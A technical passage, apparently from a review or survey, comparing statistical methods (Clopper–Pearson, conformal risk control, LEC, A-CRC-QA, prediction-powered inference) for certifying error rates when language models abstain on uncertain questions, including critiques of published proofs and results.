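A-CRC-QA, the method proposed in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, is also designed to control the average error rate, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. The paper tests it on CoQA (free-text questions about a passage) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). The target error rate is 15%, and the confidence-bound baselines use δ = 5%.

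Averaged over the two models tested, A-CRC-QA answers 46.2% of the CoQA questions, against 33.3% for Hoeffding and 39.1% for Clopper–Pearson. On MedMCQA, the figures are 58.7%, 44.9% and 51.4%. The gains over Hoeffding are therefore about 13.0 points on CoQA and 13.8 on MedMCQA, and those over Clopper–Pearson are 7.2 and 7.4. The paper's introduction reports smaller gains in retention over Hoeffding, about 6.1 points on CoQA and 7.4 on MedMCQA. The MedMCQA figure matches the gain over Clopper–Pearson, so the introduction may name the wrong baseline.

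Based on the figures in the results table, replacing Hoeffding with the exact Clopper–Pearson bound would recover a little under half of the gain on both data sets. The rest of the gain comes with a test error rate that exceeds the target more often. This happened in 1% to 3% of splits with Clopper–Pearson, 7% to 14% with A-CRC-QA and 18% to 27% with LEC. LEC also answered about 3.3% more of the questions than A-CRC-QA, so the methods with higher retention also missed the target more often.

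Some of these results are hard to reconcile. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, always releasing the most confident half of the answers gives an error rate of 19.1%, so 9.6% of all questions get a wrong answer. A-CRC-QA releases 55.3% of the answers with an error rate of 13.9%, so only 7.7% of all questions get a wrong answer. Both rules use the same scores and splits, and releasing more answers from the same ranked list cannot reduce the number of errors. A-CRC-QA's threshold varies between splits, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The reported gains from A-CRC-QA are therefore weaker evidence than the LEC and learn-then-test comparisons.

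## Recovering answers while keeping the high-probability guarantee

An exact test run in a fixed sequence removes most of the avoidable losses, but the confidence margin remains. In the nine-threshold example, the margin still causes 67 correct answers to be rejected. Collecting more labels or using each label more efficiently shrinks it. Raising the failure probability δ also shrinks it, but weakens the guarantee.

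### How many released answers a certificate needs

The easiest threshold to certify is one with no observed errors. If its true error rate were α, all m released answers would be correct with probability (1 − α)^m. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) test passes when this is at most δ, so it needs

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

For α = δ = 5%, the exact test needs at least 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4 released answers, which rounds up to 59. A Bonferroni correction over 20 candidate thresholds replaces δ with 0.25% and raises the minimum to 117. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin alone must be no larger than α, so m must be at least ln(1/δ)/(2α²), which rounds up to 600. For α = 1% and δ still at 5%, the exact test needs 299 answers and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000.

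Most models make some errors, and then the requirement depends on the gap between the true error rate e and the target. In large samples, the exact test passes when the observed rate is at least 1.645 standard errors below α (for δ = 5%). To pass 80% of the time, this limit must also be 0.84 standard errors above e. Adding the two distances and solving for m gives

m ≈ ( 1.645·√(α(1 − α)) + 0.84·√(e(1 − e)) )² / (α − e)²

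For α = 10% and e = 8%, the numerator is 0.52 and the denominator 0.0004, so m is about 1,300.

| True error rate | Gap to the 10% target | Released answers for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4 points | 300 |
| 8% | 2 points | 1,300 |
| 9% | 1 point | 5,400 |

Halving the gap between a threshold's true error rate and the 10% limit roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap and its numerator barely changes. With Hoeffding's bound, a threshold with a true error rate of 8% would need about 5,300 answers. A threshold with a true error rate of exactly 10% passes at most 5% of the time, however large the sample, so some excess abstention always remains.

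At 20% retention, getting 1,300 released answers takes 6,500 questions, but a deployer who computes the uncertainty scores first doesn't have to label every answer. None of the tests use answers that even the loosest candidate threshold would withhold, so if that threshold releases 20% of the answers, 1,300 labels are enough. This doesn't bias the tests, because the choice of what to label depends only on the scores.

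### Choosing candidates on separate data

If none of the released answers are wrong, a Bonferroni correction over N candidates multiplies the number of released answers needed by ln(N/δ)/ln(1/δ). At δ = 5%, this factor is 2.0 for 20 candidates and 2.6 for 125. The alternative is to use some of the labels to pick one candidate, then test only that candidate on the rest at the full δ. Using a third of the labels to pick the candidate multiplies the requirement by only 1.5, but the chosen candidate may be a poor one.

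Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on 378 maths problems. Their system releases an answer if the proof checker Lean has verified a formal version of it and enough of the model's 32 sampled solutions agree with it. Release depends on three cut-offs, which can be set in 125 combinations. The target was 15% with δ = 5%, and each random split had 76 problems for development and 151 for calibration. Picking one combination on the development problems and testing it once on the calibration problems produced a certificate in 12 of 20 splits, while Bonferroni over all 125 combinations produced none.

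The Bonferroni correction had almost no chance of succeeding here. It tests each combination at the 0.04% level, which requires 49 released answers even if none are wrong, while the single test requires only 19. Lean proved an answer for only 28% of the problems, or about 42 of the 151 in a calibration set.

A better selection rule might also achieve more than 12 successes. Bourigault and colleagues pick the combination that releases the most answers with a development error rate of at most 15%. This can easily leave the error rate just below the target, and a small gap takes more examples to certify. Aiming for a development error rate a few points lower would probably produce more certificates, but each would release fewer answers.

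When a system has many settings, the separate data can be used to choose the order in which to test them. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) use one part of the labeled data to discard every setting that some other setting beats on all objectives. They sort the remaining settings by estimated p-value, then run a fixed sequence test in that order on the other part. The guarantee requires independent draws and no overlap between the two parts.

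They tried this on 6,480 settings of a text classifier that can skip some of its computation, aiming to minimise computation while limiting the loss of accuracy. Bonferroni at their δ of 10% would have tested each setting at 0.0015%. On all five tasks, Pareto testing found certified settings that used less computation than those found by the other valid methods, including the split method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, which orders settings by p-value alone. In an experiment with abstention, it also offered better combinations of computation and abstention rate than the split method.

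The same idea helps with a single threshold if the score places some errors among the most confident answers. In the twelve-answer example, a mistake at rank 3 raises the error rate to 33%, and testing thresholds from strict to loose would stop there. But the threshold at rank 10 releases more answers than those at ranks 3 to 9 and has a lower error rate than any of them. Pareto testing would drop those seven thresholds and go from rank 2 to rank 10. If the error rate rises steadily, there are no thresholds to skip, and the labels are better used for the test.

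### Adding machine-labelled answers

Unlabelled questions are usually plentiful, and another model can judge the answers to them. Treating its verdicts as true labels breaks the guarantee, because the judge makes mistakes too. Prediction-powered inference uses the true labels to correct for them:

estimated error rate = judge's error rate on unlabelled answers + (true error rate − judge's error rate) on labelled answers

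This estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the judge is. With many unlabelled answers, nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the bracketed term, which varies little if the judge is usually right.

Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn the estimate into upper bounds for setting a threshold. They assume that the labelled, unlabelled and future questions are independent draws from one distribution. Their general version applies a betting bound or a normal approximation to the corrected losses. For 0/1 losses, they also offer an exact version that splits δ between two Clopper–Pearson bounds. One covers the share of unlabelled answers that the judge marks wrong, and the other covers the share of answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts. The sum of the two is an upper bound on the true error rate.

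An invented example shows when each version helps. Suppose 8% of released answers are wrong, and the judge misses an eighth of those errors and rejects 0.5% of correct released answers. There are 10,000 unlabelled released answers. The exact version splits δ into 0.5% for the first bound and 4.5% for the second. The table gives the upper bounds if all observed rates equal the true ones.

| Labelled released answers | Exact bound, labels only | Exact version with judge | Normal approximation with judge |
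|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.9% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 9.9% | 8.8% |

The exact version helps a little with 200 labels and hurts with 1,000. It adds two margins and doesn't subtract the correct answers that the judge rejected. The normal approximation gives much lower bounds, but with 200 labels it relies on about three disagreements between the judge and the true labels, which is too few to trust it.

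The experiments follow the same pattern. On an image task with 130 labels, Einbinder and colleagues found that the normal approximation missed its target in 18% of runs, above the permitted 10%. In another task, a language model classifying film reviews could stop reading early, and the method limited the loss of accuracy among reviews where it had stopped. With 300 labels, the exact version allowed earlier stopping than labels alone at most points in the text, while the betting version allowed none. With 4,000 labels, the exact version lost its advantage and the betting version did better than labels alone.

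The judge also needs information that the answering model lacks. If a classifier judges its own top answers, it marks every one correct, and the estimate then depends entirely on the correction term. A separate judge may need training, and *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) points out that without a good pre-trained model, some of the labels must be used to train one.

### Looking more than once, and choosing what to label

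A deployer whose threshold narrowly fails will want to collect more labels and test again. With the exact binomial test, retesting breaks the guarantee. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, a single test at the 5% significance level passes 5% of the time, but testing again after doubling the sample raises the chance of at least one pass to about 8%.

The betting approach allows any number of looks at the labels, because its 5% limit covers the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 20. A rule is anytime-valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it deploys as labels accumulate meets the target. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses the same definition and also aims for the error rate to approach the target from below as labels accumulate.

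For the threshold with a true error rate of 8% and a target of 10%, the best stake multiplies the wealth by 0.8 after an error and by 1.022 after a correct answer. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of 0.00237 per released answer, so reaching a wealth of 20 takes about ln(20)/0.00237, or 1,260 released answers. The exact test needs about 1,300 for an 80% chance of success, and the other 20% of the time it fails with no second attempt. The betting test can continue and will eventually succeed, though sometimes only after several thousand answers. In practice the best stake is unknown, so betting takes longer.

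No other sequential test could do much better. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives a lower bound on the average number of answers any such test needs, which is about 1,120 here. The bound grows in proportion to ln(1/δ) and, for small gaps, to one over the gap squared, so halving a small gap still roughly quadruples the bound, even with repeated looks.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, let the system check the guarantee repeatedly as data arrive and choose which questions to label. The system requests a label for each new question with some probability q, which must stay above a fixed minimum. If it gets the label, it multiplies the loss by 1/q, and otherwise it records zero, so the estimate of the average loss stays unbiased. Using a model's prediction of the loss can reduce the variance further, and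 a bad prediction slows certification but doesn't break the guarantee.

Given a good prediction, the best q is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss for that question. For an answer that is wrong with probability p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The system should therefore request a label about 3.3 times as often for an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong as for one with a 2% chance.

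Xu and colleagues tested this with a 10% target, δ = 5% and a budget to label 30% of the data. On simulated data and ImageNet, choosing labels this way got closer to the best safe setting than labelling everything or a random 30%, for the same number of labels. All the methods missed the target in fewer than 5% of runs. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a similar combination to measure the overall error rate of a fixed language model.

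Xu and colleagues' method doesn't control the selective error rate as it stands. It assumes a monotone risk, and Khosravi and Huo note that its bets count every question, not just the released ones. Khosravi and Huo's method bets on the linear loss at each of 15 candidate thresholds, with a Bonferroni correction. It suits systems where an automatic check labels every answer. However, it also assumes that the error rate rises as the threshold loosens. Its bound on the error rate among answers actually released is α plus a term that shrinks as more are released.

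If the aim is to certify thresholds for independent draws, testing them in a fixed sequence, from strictest to loosest, could replace both the Bonferroni correction and the monotone assumption. The system would release answers at a threshold only after the wealth at that threshold and at every stricter candidate had reached 1/δ. The usual argument for fixed sequence tests would then apply.

### Labels for a better score or for calibration

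Labels can also go towards a better uncertainty score. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower limit on abstention that no score can beat. For 0/1 errors, a model with overall error rate μ must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. A perfect score reaches this limit by withholding only wrong answers. Any further abstention at the ideal threshold comes from imperfect ranking. For one language model that labels names in text, with μ = 24% and α = 10%, the limit is 15.6%. For a smaller model with μ = 42%, it is 35.6%, and only a better model can lower it.

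In the nine-threshold example, μ is 20% and the limit is 11.1%. A perfect score would keep all 800 correct answers. The actual score keeps 667 at the 740 threshold, so 133 correct answers are lost to imperfect ranking, compared with 67 lost to the margin. Four times as many calibration labels would halve the margin and recover perhaps 30 to 35 of the 67. Improving the score could recover more, but nobody can know in advance how many answers a given number of training labels would recover.

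With a better score, the margin also rejects fewer correct answers, because more of the borderline answers are wrong. In the Lean experiment, replacing the model that translates answers into formal statements raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%. Bonferroni then produced a certificate in 17 of 20 splits instead of none, with the same 151 calibration problems. The system released answers to about 48% of problems, and 98% of those answers were correct.

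Even with that gain, the system was not useful at its target error limit of 15%, because the model's most common answer was wrong only 9% of the time with no abstention.

Collecting more calibration labels should come first when there are too few to certify anything, since even a perfect score needs 59 released answers at α = δ = 5%. Once the margin is down to one or two percentage points, improving the score usually helps more. Labels used to train or choose the score can't also be used for calibration. A system can also try again before abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends a language-model judge's uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation, and reports more accepted verdicts than with plain abstention under the same kind of Clopper–Pearson guarantee.

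### What a larger failure probability buys

Raising δ lets a threshold pass on weaker evidence. The last column of this table shows the maximum number of errors the exact test allows among 700 released answers at a 10% error target.

| δ | Answers needed with no errors, α = 5% | Answers for an 80% chance, α = 10%, true rate 8% | Errors accepted in 700, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 2,100 | 51 |
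| 5% | 59 | 1,300 | 56 |
| 10% | 45 | 940 | 59 |
| 20% | 32 | 580 | 62 |

Raising δ from 5% to 10% cuts the number of labels needed for the 8% threshold by more than a quarter. With a fixed set of labels, the gain is smaller. Allowing three more errors in 700 adds 0.4 percentage points of margin, which increases retention by about 1.1 points if 35% of borderline answers are wrong. In the nine-threshold example, raising δ has no effect until it reaches 21%. At that point, the 700 threshold passes and adds 37 correct answers.

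A larger δ does less harm when the calibration set is large. With 700 released answers, testing a 10% target at δ = 20% is almost the same as testing an 11% target at δ = 5%, which allows up to 63 errors. A threshold with a true error rate of 12% would pass the 10% test only about 0.5% of the time. With 70 released answers, it would pass about 7% of the time. A deployer who has plenty of labels and can accept an 11% error rate could therefore reasonably choose δ = 20%, but one with few labels would risk exceeding the target by more.

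Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value for δ. The right choice also depends on how many thresholds a deployer will use. If a deployer recalibrates monthly for a year on independent data, with δ = 5% each time, the chance that at least one threshold misses the target could be as high as 46%. Keeping that chance to 5% across all twelve would require a δ of about 0.4% each time.

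### What to fix before seeing the labels

The failure probability δ applies to the whole procedure, so it holds only if the deployer would have followed the same procedure whatever the labels showed. Someone who raises δ until a threshold passes will always end up deploying that threshold, even if it is unsafe. Testing one threshold at 5% and then at 10% if it fails is equivalent to testing it at 10%, so the deployer should report 10%.

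The same applies to α. In the nine-threshold example, the 95% upper bound at the 700 threshold is 11.0%, but that bound holds for a threshold chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a deployer who sees the bound, decides that 11% is acceptable, and so chooses the threshold and the target together. Bonferroni bounds hold for all nine thresholds at once, so the deployer can look at the Bonferroni bound at 700, which is about 12.1%, and then decide whether it is acceptable.

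The candidates include other choices made using the calibration set, as well as the thresholds. If a deployer tries five uncertainty scores on that set and keeps the one that certifies the most answers, the chance of deploying an unsafe threshold could be as high as 25%. Changing the prompt, or the rule for counting an answer as correct, has a similar effect. Bourigault and colleagues therefore require the whole pipeline, from generating answers to checking proofs, to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels.

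A deployer who expects to need a second attempt can test the first score at 3% and reserve 2% for another. The total stays at 5%, even if both attempts use the same labels.

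## Calibrating on average error instead of a confidence bound

A high-probability guarantee always needs a margin against an unlucky calibration set. A deployer who only needs an acceptable average error across calibration sets can drop most of that margin, because lucky and unlucky sets then offset each other. In the nine-threshold example, this would recover all 67 correct answers that the margin rejects. A short proof justifies calibrating on the average for losses that never fall as the threshold loosens. The proof does not cover the selective error rate, but LEC uses the same reasoning for it anyway.

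### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved an average guarantee for any bounded monotone loss. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration question i at threshold λ, and let B be the largest value the loss can take. The rule picks the loosest threshold with

( L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next question is then at most α. If no threshold passes, the system uses its strictest setting, which must have a loss of at most α on every question. Abstaining on every question meets this condition because its loss is 0.

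The rule adds B, the largest possible loss, because the next question's loss is unknown at calibration time. This lowers the allowed observed average only slightly, to 9.91% with 1,000 questions, a 10% target and B = 1. Integrating Hoeffding's inequality over all possible sizes of miss also gives an average guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive that version for comparison, and with 1,000 questions it requires an observed average of about 8.0% or lower.

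The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose someone could see the next question's loss too. Let λ* be the loosest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α.
2. The next loss is at most B. Any threshold that passes the rule therefore also has a full average of at most α, so the chosen threshold λ̂ is never looser than λ*.
3. The loss never falls as the threshold loosens, so the next question's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ*.
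4. The value of λ* depends on which n + 1 questions there are, but not on which of them came last. Under exchangeability, the next question is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ* is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α.

Only the comparison between λ̂ and λ* in step 3 needs a monotone loss.

The answered-and-wrong rate meets that requirement. For each question, the loss is 0 while the system withholds the answer. Once the threshold reaches the answer's score, the loss permanently becomes 1 if the answer is wrong and stays 0 if it is right. With B = 1, the rule is the conformal abstention rule of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which lets the system release up to 99 wrong answers among 1,000 questions at a 10% target.

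For this loss, the proof is a counting argument. The next answer can be released and wrong only if it is one of the 100 most confident errors among all 1,001 questions. Each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the next one, so the probability of releasing a wrong answer is at most 100/1,001, just under 10%.

The rule is also close to the best possible for its guarantee. If the questions are independent draws, the loss is never negative and losses don't jump at any threshold named in advance with positive probability, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least

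α − 2B / (n + 1)

unless the system can already release everything within its target. With 1,000 questions, a 10% target and B = 1, the expected loss is between 9.8% and 10%. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

One of their experiments used a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, and measured loss as the share of polyp pixels the model missed. The target loss was 10%. Across 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. With that much spread, a large share of the splits must have exceeded 10%, which a guarantee on the average allows.

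### LEC: a running total for selective error

The selective error rate is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both change with the threshold. LEC avoids the ratio by using an equivalent target: a mean linear loss of at most 0 over calibration sets and new questions.

The algorithm needs one pass through the calibration answers.

1. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
2. Keep a running total, adding 1 − α for each error and subtracting α for each correct answer.
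3. Set the threshold at the last position where the total is −1 or lower. If there is none, abstain on everything.

After m answers with k errors, the total is k − αm, so a position passes if it has at most αm − 1 errors. The 1 plays the same role as B in conformal risk control. The direct equivalent of B would be 1 − α, the largest possible linear loss, but LEC uses the slightly larger value of 1.

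LEC presents this as a finite-sample theorem, but the theorem is false. It states that if the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, the marginal selective error rate is at most α whenever the system releases anything. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues, including three people who co-wrote LEC, gave an exact counterexample. The linear loss falls each time the system releases another correct answer, so the proof step that requires a monotone loss fails.

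This example of the rule uses 20 calibration answers, with errors at ranks 8, 13, 16 and 19, and a 20% target. The last column is the exact binomial p-value, which would have to be 5% or less for a threshold to pass at δ = 5%.

| Answers released | Errors | Running total | Passes LEC | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −1.0 | yes | 33% |
| 7 | 0 | −1.4 | yes | 21% |
| 8 | 1 | −0.6 | no | 50% |
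| 10 | 1 | −1.0 | yes | 38% |
| 12 | 1 | −1.4 | yes | 27% |
| 13 | 2 | −0.6 | no | 50% |
| 15 | 2 | −1.0 | yes | 40% |
| 16 | 3 | −0.2 | no | 60% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.0 | no | 63% |

LEC releases 15 answers, 13 of them correct. It continues past the failures at 8 and 13 because later correct answers bring the total back down to −1. The Clopper–Pearson rule releases no answers. Its lowest p-value is 21%, for the seven correct answers at the start, and even an unbroken run would need 14 correct answers to pass.

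The p-value of 40% at the chosen threshold shows that these data are weak evidence about the threshold's true error rate. Two or fewer errors in 15 answers would be an ordinary result if that rate were 20%, or even 25%. LEC's claim is only that such thresholds meet the target on average.

In the nine-threshold example, the total is exactly −1 at the 740 threshold and positive at the two looser ones, so LEC releases 740 answers.

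### Why the buffer doesn't grow

The exact test also sets a limit on the number of errors, so the two rules are easy to compare. The table uses a 10% target and δ = 5%.

| Answers released | Errors expected at a 10% rate | Most errors LEC allows | Most errors the exact test allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 700 | 70 | 69 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 950 |

LEC's limit is always one error below the expected number, while the exact test's limit is 6, then 14, then 50 errors below it. The number of errors in m answers has a standard deviation of √(mα(1 − α)), and a test that wrongly accepts a threshold at most 5% of the time needs a limit about 1.645 standard deviations below the expected number, αm. With a hundred times as many answers, the margin is therefore about ten times as large, measured in errors.

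An average guarantee does not have to cover that variation. If one calibration set happens to contain 10 errors too few and another 10 too many, the thresholds they produce miss in opposite directions, and the misses cancel in the average. The guarantee then only has to allow for the one new question outside the calibration set, which can add at most one error however large the set is. Conformal risk control uses this reasoning, which is exact for a monotone loss. For the linear loss, the misses may not cancel completely.

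LEC's buffer, as a share of released answers, is 1/m. It is 1 percentage point at 100 answers and 0.01 points at 10,000, where the exact test's buffer is still 0.5 points. The two rules are therefore similar in practice when the calibration set is large, but with a small set, LEC can release answers when the exact test releases none, as in the 20-answer case.

With no errors, LEC passes as soon as αm reaches 1, so it needs 1/α released answers.

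| Target | LEC | Exact test, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |

The exact test needs about three times as many correct answers because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. However, a run of 1/α correct answers is weak evidence of a low error rate. Such a run happens about 35% of the time when the true error rate is α, and more than 10% of the time when it is 2α.

### Two models with one error budget

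Wang and colleagues also extend LEC to systems with two models. The first model answers if its uncertainty score is at or below its threshold. Otherwise the question goes to the second model, which has a separate score and threshold. If that score is also above its threshold, the system abstains.

Calibrating each model's threshold separately does not control the system's error rate. In an invented example with 1,000 questions and a 10% target, the first model releases 500 answers, 50 of them wrong. The second model, calibrated on all 1,000 questions, would release 700 answers with 70 errors, which also meets the target. But the first model has already answered 500 of those 700 questions, and they are easy ones on which the second model would make only 20 errors. The second model's other 200 answers contain 50 errors. Together, the two models release 700 answers with 100 errors, an error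 rate of 14.3%.

Joint calibration avoids this by treating the two models as one system. For each pair of thresholds, it counts how many answers the system would release on the calibration questions and how many of those would be wrong. The pair passes if the number of wrong answers minus α times the number of released answers is at most −1. Among the pairs that pass, the method picks the one that releases the most answers. One model's error rate can then exceed the target if the other's is far enough below it.

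The search covers every combination of the two models' observed scores. With 5,000 calibration questions, that is up to 25 million pairs, but the search runs only once, before deployment. The published guarantee for routing relies on the same argument as the single-model guarantee, so it also lacks a valid finite-sample proof.

In the LEC experiments on CommonsenseQA, joint calibration kept the average error rate within the target, but separate calibration did not. The table compares how many correct answers routing released with how many the better of its two models released alone. The last column follows from the first model's share of released answers, because every question that model declines goes to the second.

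| First and second model | Target | Correct answers, better single model | Correct answers, routing | Questions sent to the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5% | 1,579 | 1,610 | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 5% | 2,624 | 2,700 | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 10% | 3,329 | 3,469 | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 5% | 2,789 | 2,895 | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA-3.1-70B | 10% | 3,524 | 3,629 | 22.2% |

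Routing releases 2% to 4% more correct answers than the better single model. The paper highlights a larger gain for the first pair, from 20.3% retention with Qwen2.5-3B alone to 33.9% with routing. But LLaMA-3.1-8B alone reaches 33.4%, so nearly all of that gain comes from adding the stronger model.

The stronger reason to route is cost, and the saving depends on how many questions the second model processes. The paper instead counts how many released answers come from the second model, which leaves out the questions it processes and then declines. For Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-70B at the 5% target, LEC lowers that count by more than a fifth compared with Clopper–Pearson. But the share of questions that LLaMA processes falls only from 60.2% to 56.2%, a relative drop of about 7%.

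### A-CRC-QA: stopping at the first failure

LEC can deploy a threshold that passes only because of a brief dip in the running total. A-CRC-QA is designed to ignore such dips by requiring the total to be low enough at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, so in effect it stops at the first failure. This makes the observed risk monotone, because it amounts to checking the highest total so far, which can never fall as the threshold loosens.

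The method adds a small correction for finite samples. With it, the running total must be at or below −(1 − α)n/(n + 1) at every position up to the chosen one. That limit is close to −0.85 for the paper's 15% target. After one answer, the total is −0.15 at best, so under the formula as printed, the first position always fails and the rule releases nothing. The same is true of any target below about 50%. The experiments do release answers, so the code must start checking later. At a 15% target, the earliest workable start is the sixth answer, provided the first six are all correct.

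Suppose the check starts at the fifth answer in the 20-answer case, where the limit is −0.76. The total is low enough for five, six and seven answers, but the error at rank 8 raises it to −0.6, above the limit, so the rule releases seven answers while LEC releases 15. In the nine-threshold example, if the check starts at 200, every total up to the 740 threshold is −1 or lower, and the two rules agree. Stopping early therefore reduces retention mainly when the calibration set is small or the score ranks errors among the most confident answers.

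*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* makes a weaker claim than the LEC paper. For independent draws, as the calibration set grows without limit, the expected linear loss on the next question can't stay above 0. If retention also stays above some fixed positive level, the marginal selective error rate can't stay above α. The paper states that this should not be read as a guarantee for any particular sample size.

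The proof relies on the observed mean loss being close to the true mean loss at every threshold simultaneously, given enough data. This also gives LEC the same asymptotic guarantee. At LEC's threshold the observed mean loss is below 0, so the true mean loss can exceed 0 by at most the largest gap between the observed and true values, and that gap vanishes as the sample grows. Monotonising is therefore not needed for the asymptotic guarantee, and any benefit from it must come at realistic sample sizes.

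The paper measures this by varying the number of calibration questions, with a 15% target.

| Calibration questions | CoQA retention | CoQA splits above target | MedMCQA retention | MedMCQA splits above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.8% | 26% | 42.1% | 20% |
| 500 | 41.8% | 17% | 54.3% | 12% |
| 1,500 | 48.0% | 12% | 60.2% | 8% |

The average error rate stays below 15% throughout, rising from 12.7% to 14.5% on CoQA as the sample grows.

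The paper also tests A-CRC-QA without the monotonising step, and those results don't fit its figures for LEC. Without that step, the two rules are almost identical. Both take the loosest threshold that passes, and the required total is about −0.85 in one and −1 in the other, a difference worth about one correct answer. Yet on CoQA the paper reports 55.7% retention with 65% of splits above the target for A-CRC-QA without monotonising, and 49.5% retention with 25.5% of splits above the target for LEC. The gap on MedMCQA is just as large. This makes the reported benefit of monotonising hard to trust.

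Angelopoulos and colleagues handle a non-monotone loss differently, with a method that does have a finite-sample proof. It replaces each question's loss with its highest value at the current threshold or any stricter one. For selective error, this removes all credit for correct answers, because a question has a loss of 0 when the system withholds its answer, so the replacement can never be negative. With the added buffer, no threshold passes. The A-CRC-QA paper reports 12.8% retention on CoQA and 18.9% on MedMCQA for this variant, which is possible only if the strictest candidate already releases some answers. But the proof requires that the strictest setting never have a positive linear loss, and a setting that releases answers will sometimes release an error.

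## When the tighter rule misses its target, and what a repair costs

LEC's buffer of one error does not guarantee the average error rate stated in its theorem for exchangeable data. Some repairs have proofs, but they lose most of LEC's gains, and in the published experiments they usually release fewer answers than an ordinary high-probability test.

### Where the proof breaks

The proof in the LEC paper by Wang and colleagues replaces the next question's expected linear loss at the chosen threshold with the average loss of all n + 1 questions at that threshold. Exchangeability justifies this step, in expectation, for a threshold fixed in advance. But LEC chooses its threshold to make the loss on the calibration questions low, without using the next question, so the next question's loss will tend to be higher than the average calibration loss.

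For example, suppose there are five calibration questions, the target is 20%, the model is wrong 25% of the time and its uncertainty scores are noise. LEC releases answers only if the running total of the linear loss reaches −1. Each correct answer contributes −0.2, so all five calibration answers must be correct, which happens in 24% of calibration sets. In those sets, the next question's score falls below the threshold with probability 5/6, and its answer is wrong 25% of the time. Its expected loss is therefore 5/6 × (0.25 − 0.20), or about +0.04. The marginal selective error rate is 25%, because every released answer has that chance of being wrong.

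Conformal risk control also fits its threshold to the calibration questions alone, but its proof requires a monotone loss, meaning one that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The linear loss can rise, because withholding a correct answer changes that question's loss from −α to 0.

A larger buffer would not make the theorem hold, because no rule that sets a threshold from calibration labels can keep the marginal selective error rate at or below α for every distribution, unless it never releases an answer. Any other rule releases answers for some pattern of right and wrong calibration answers. A model whose scores are noise and whose error rate is above α can produce that pattern by chance, and its released answers will then be wrong too often.

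Wang and colleagues give an example of this in their paper on stability-compensated calibration. A model is wrong 40% of the time, the target is 20%, and the system abstains unless 20 separate labelled answers are all correct, which certifies a threshold. This happens about once in 27,000 attempts. The system almost never answers, but its marginal selective error rate is still 40%. A valid theorem has to assume something about the distribution or allow for some failures, as δ does.

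### A counterexample with a useful score

When the score is just noise, there is no safe threshold for LEC to find. Wang and colleagues' main counterexample is harder to dismiss, because the system could safely release more than 60% of its answers. In this example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target error rate is 20%. Answers are correct if they score below 0.10, wrong from 0.10 to 0.20, correct from 0.20 to 0.60, and wrong above that.

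| Threshold | Retention | Selective error rate | Mean linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0% | −0.020 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 50% | +0.060 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 16.7% | −0.020 |
| 0.625 | 62.5% | 20% | 0 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 50% | +0.300 |

A set of 25 calibration answers has, on average, 2.5 answers in each of the first two bands and 10 in each of the last two. The next table shows the results of applying LEC to four possible calibration sets. Each threshold is the average position of the last released score, given the counts.

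| Calibration answers in the four bands | Released by LEC | Threshold | True selective error rate | Mean linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 10, 10 | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 3, 2, 10, 10 | 15 | 0.564 | 17.7% | −0.013 |
| 3, 1, 11, 10 | 16 | 0.636 | 21.4% | +0.009 |
| 3, 0, 12, 10 | 17 | 0.673 | 25.7% | +0.038 |

In the last two sets, the second band has few errors by chance. This leaves room for more errors under LEC's rule, so the threshold extends into the fourth band, where every answer is wrong. Unlucky sets should offset these misses by producing thresholds that are too strict. But in the first set, LEC finds no threshold and abstains, which contributes a loss of 0, whereas a threshold of 0.60 would have contributed −0.02.

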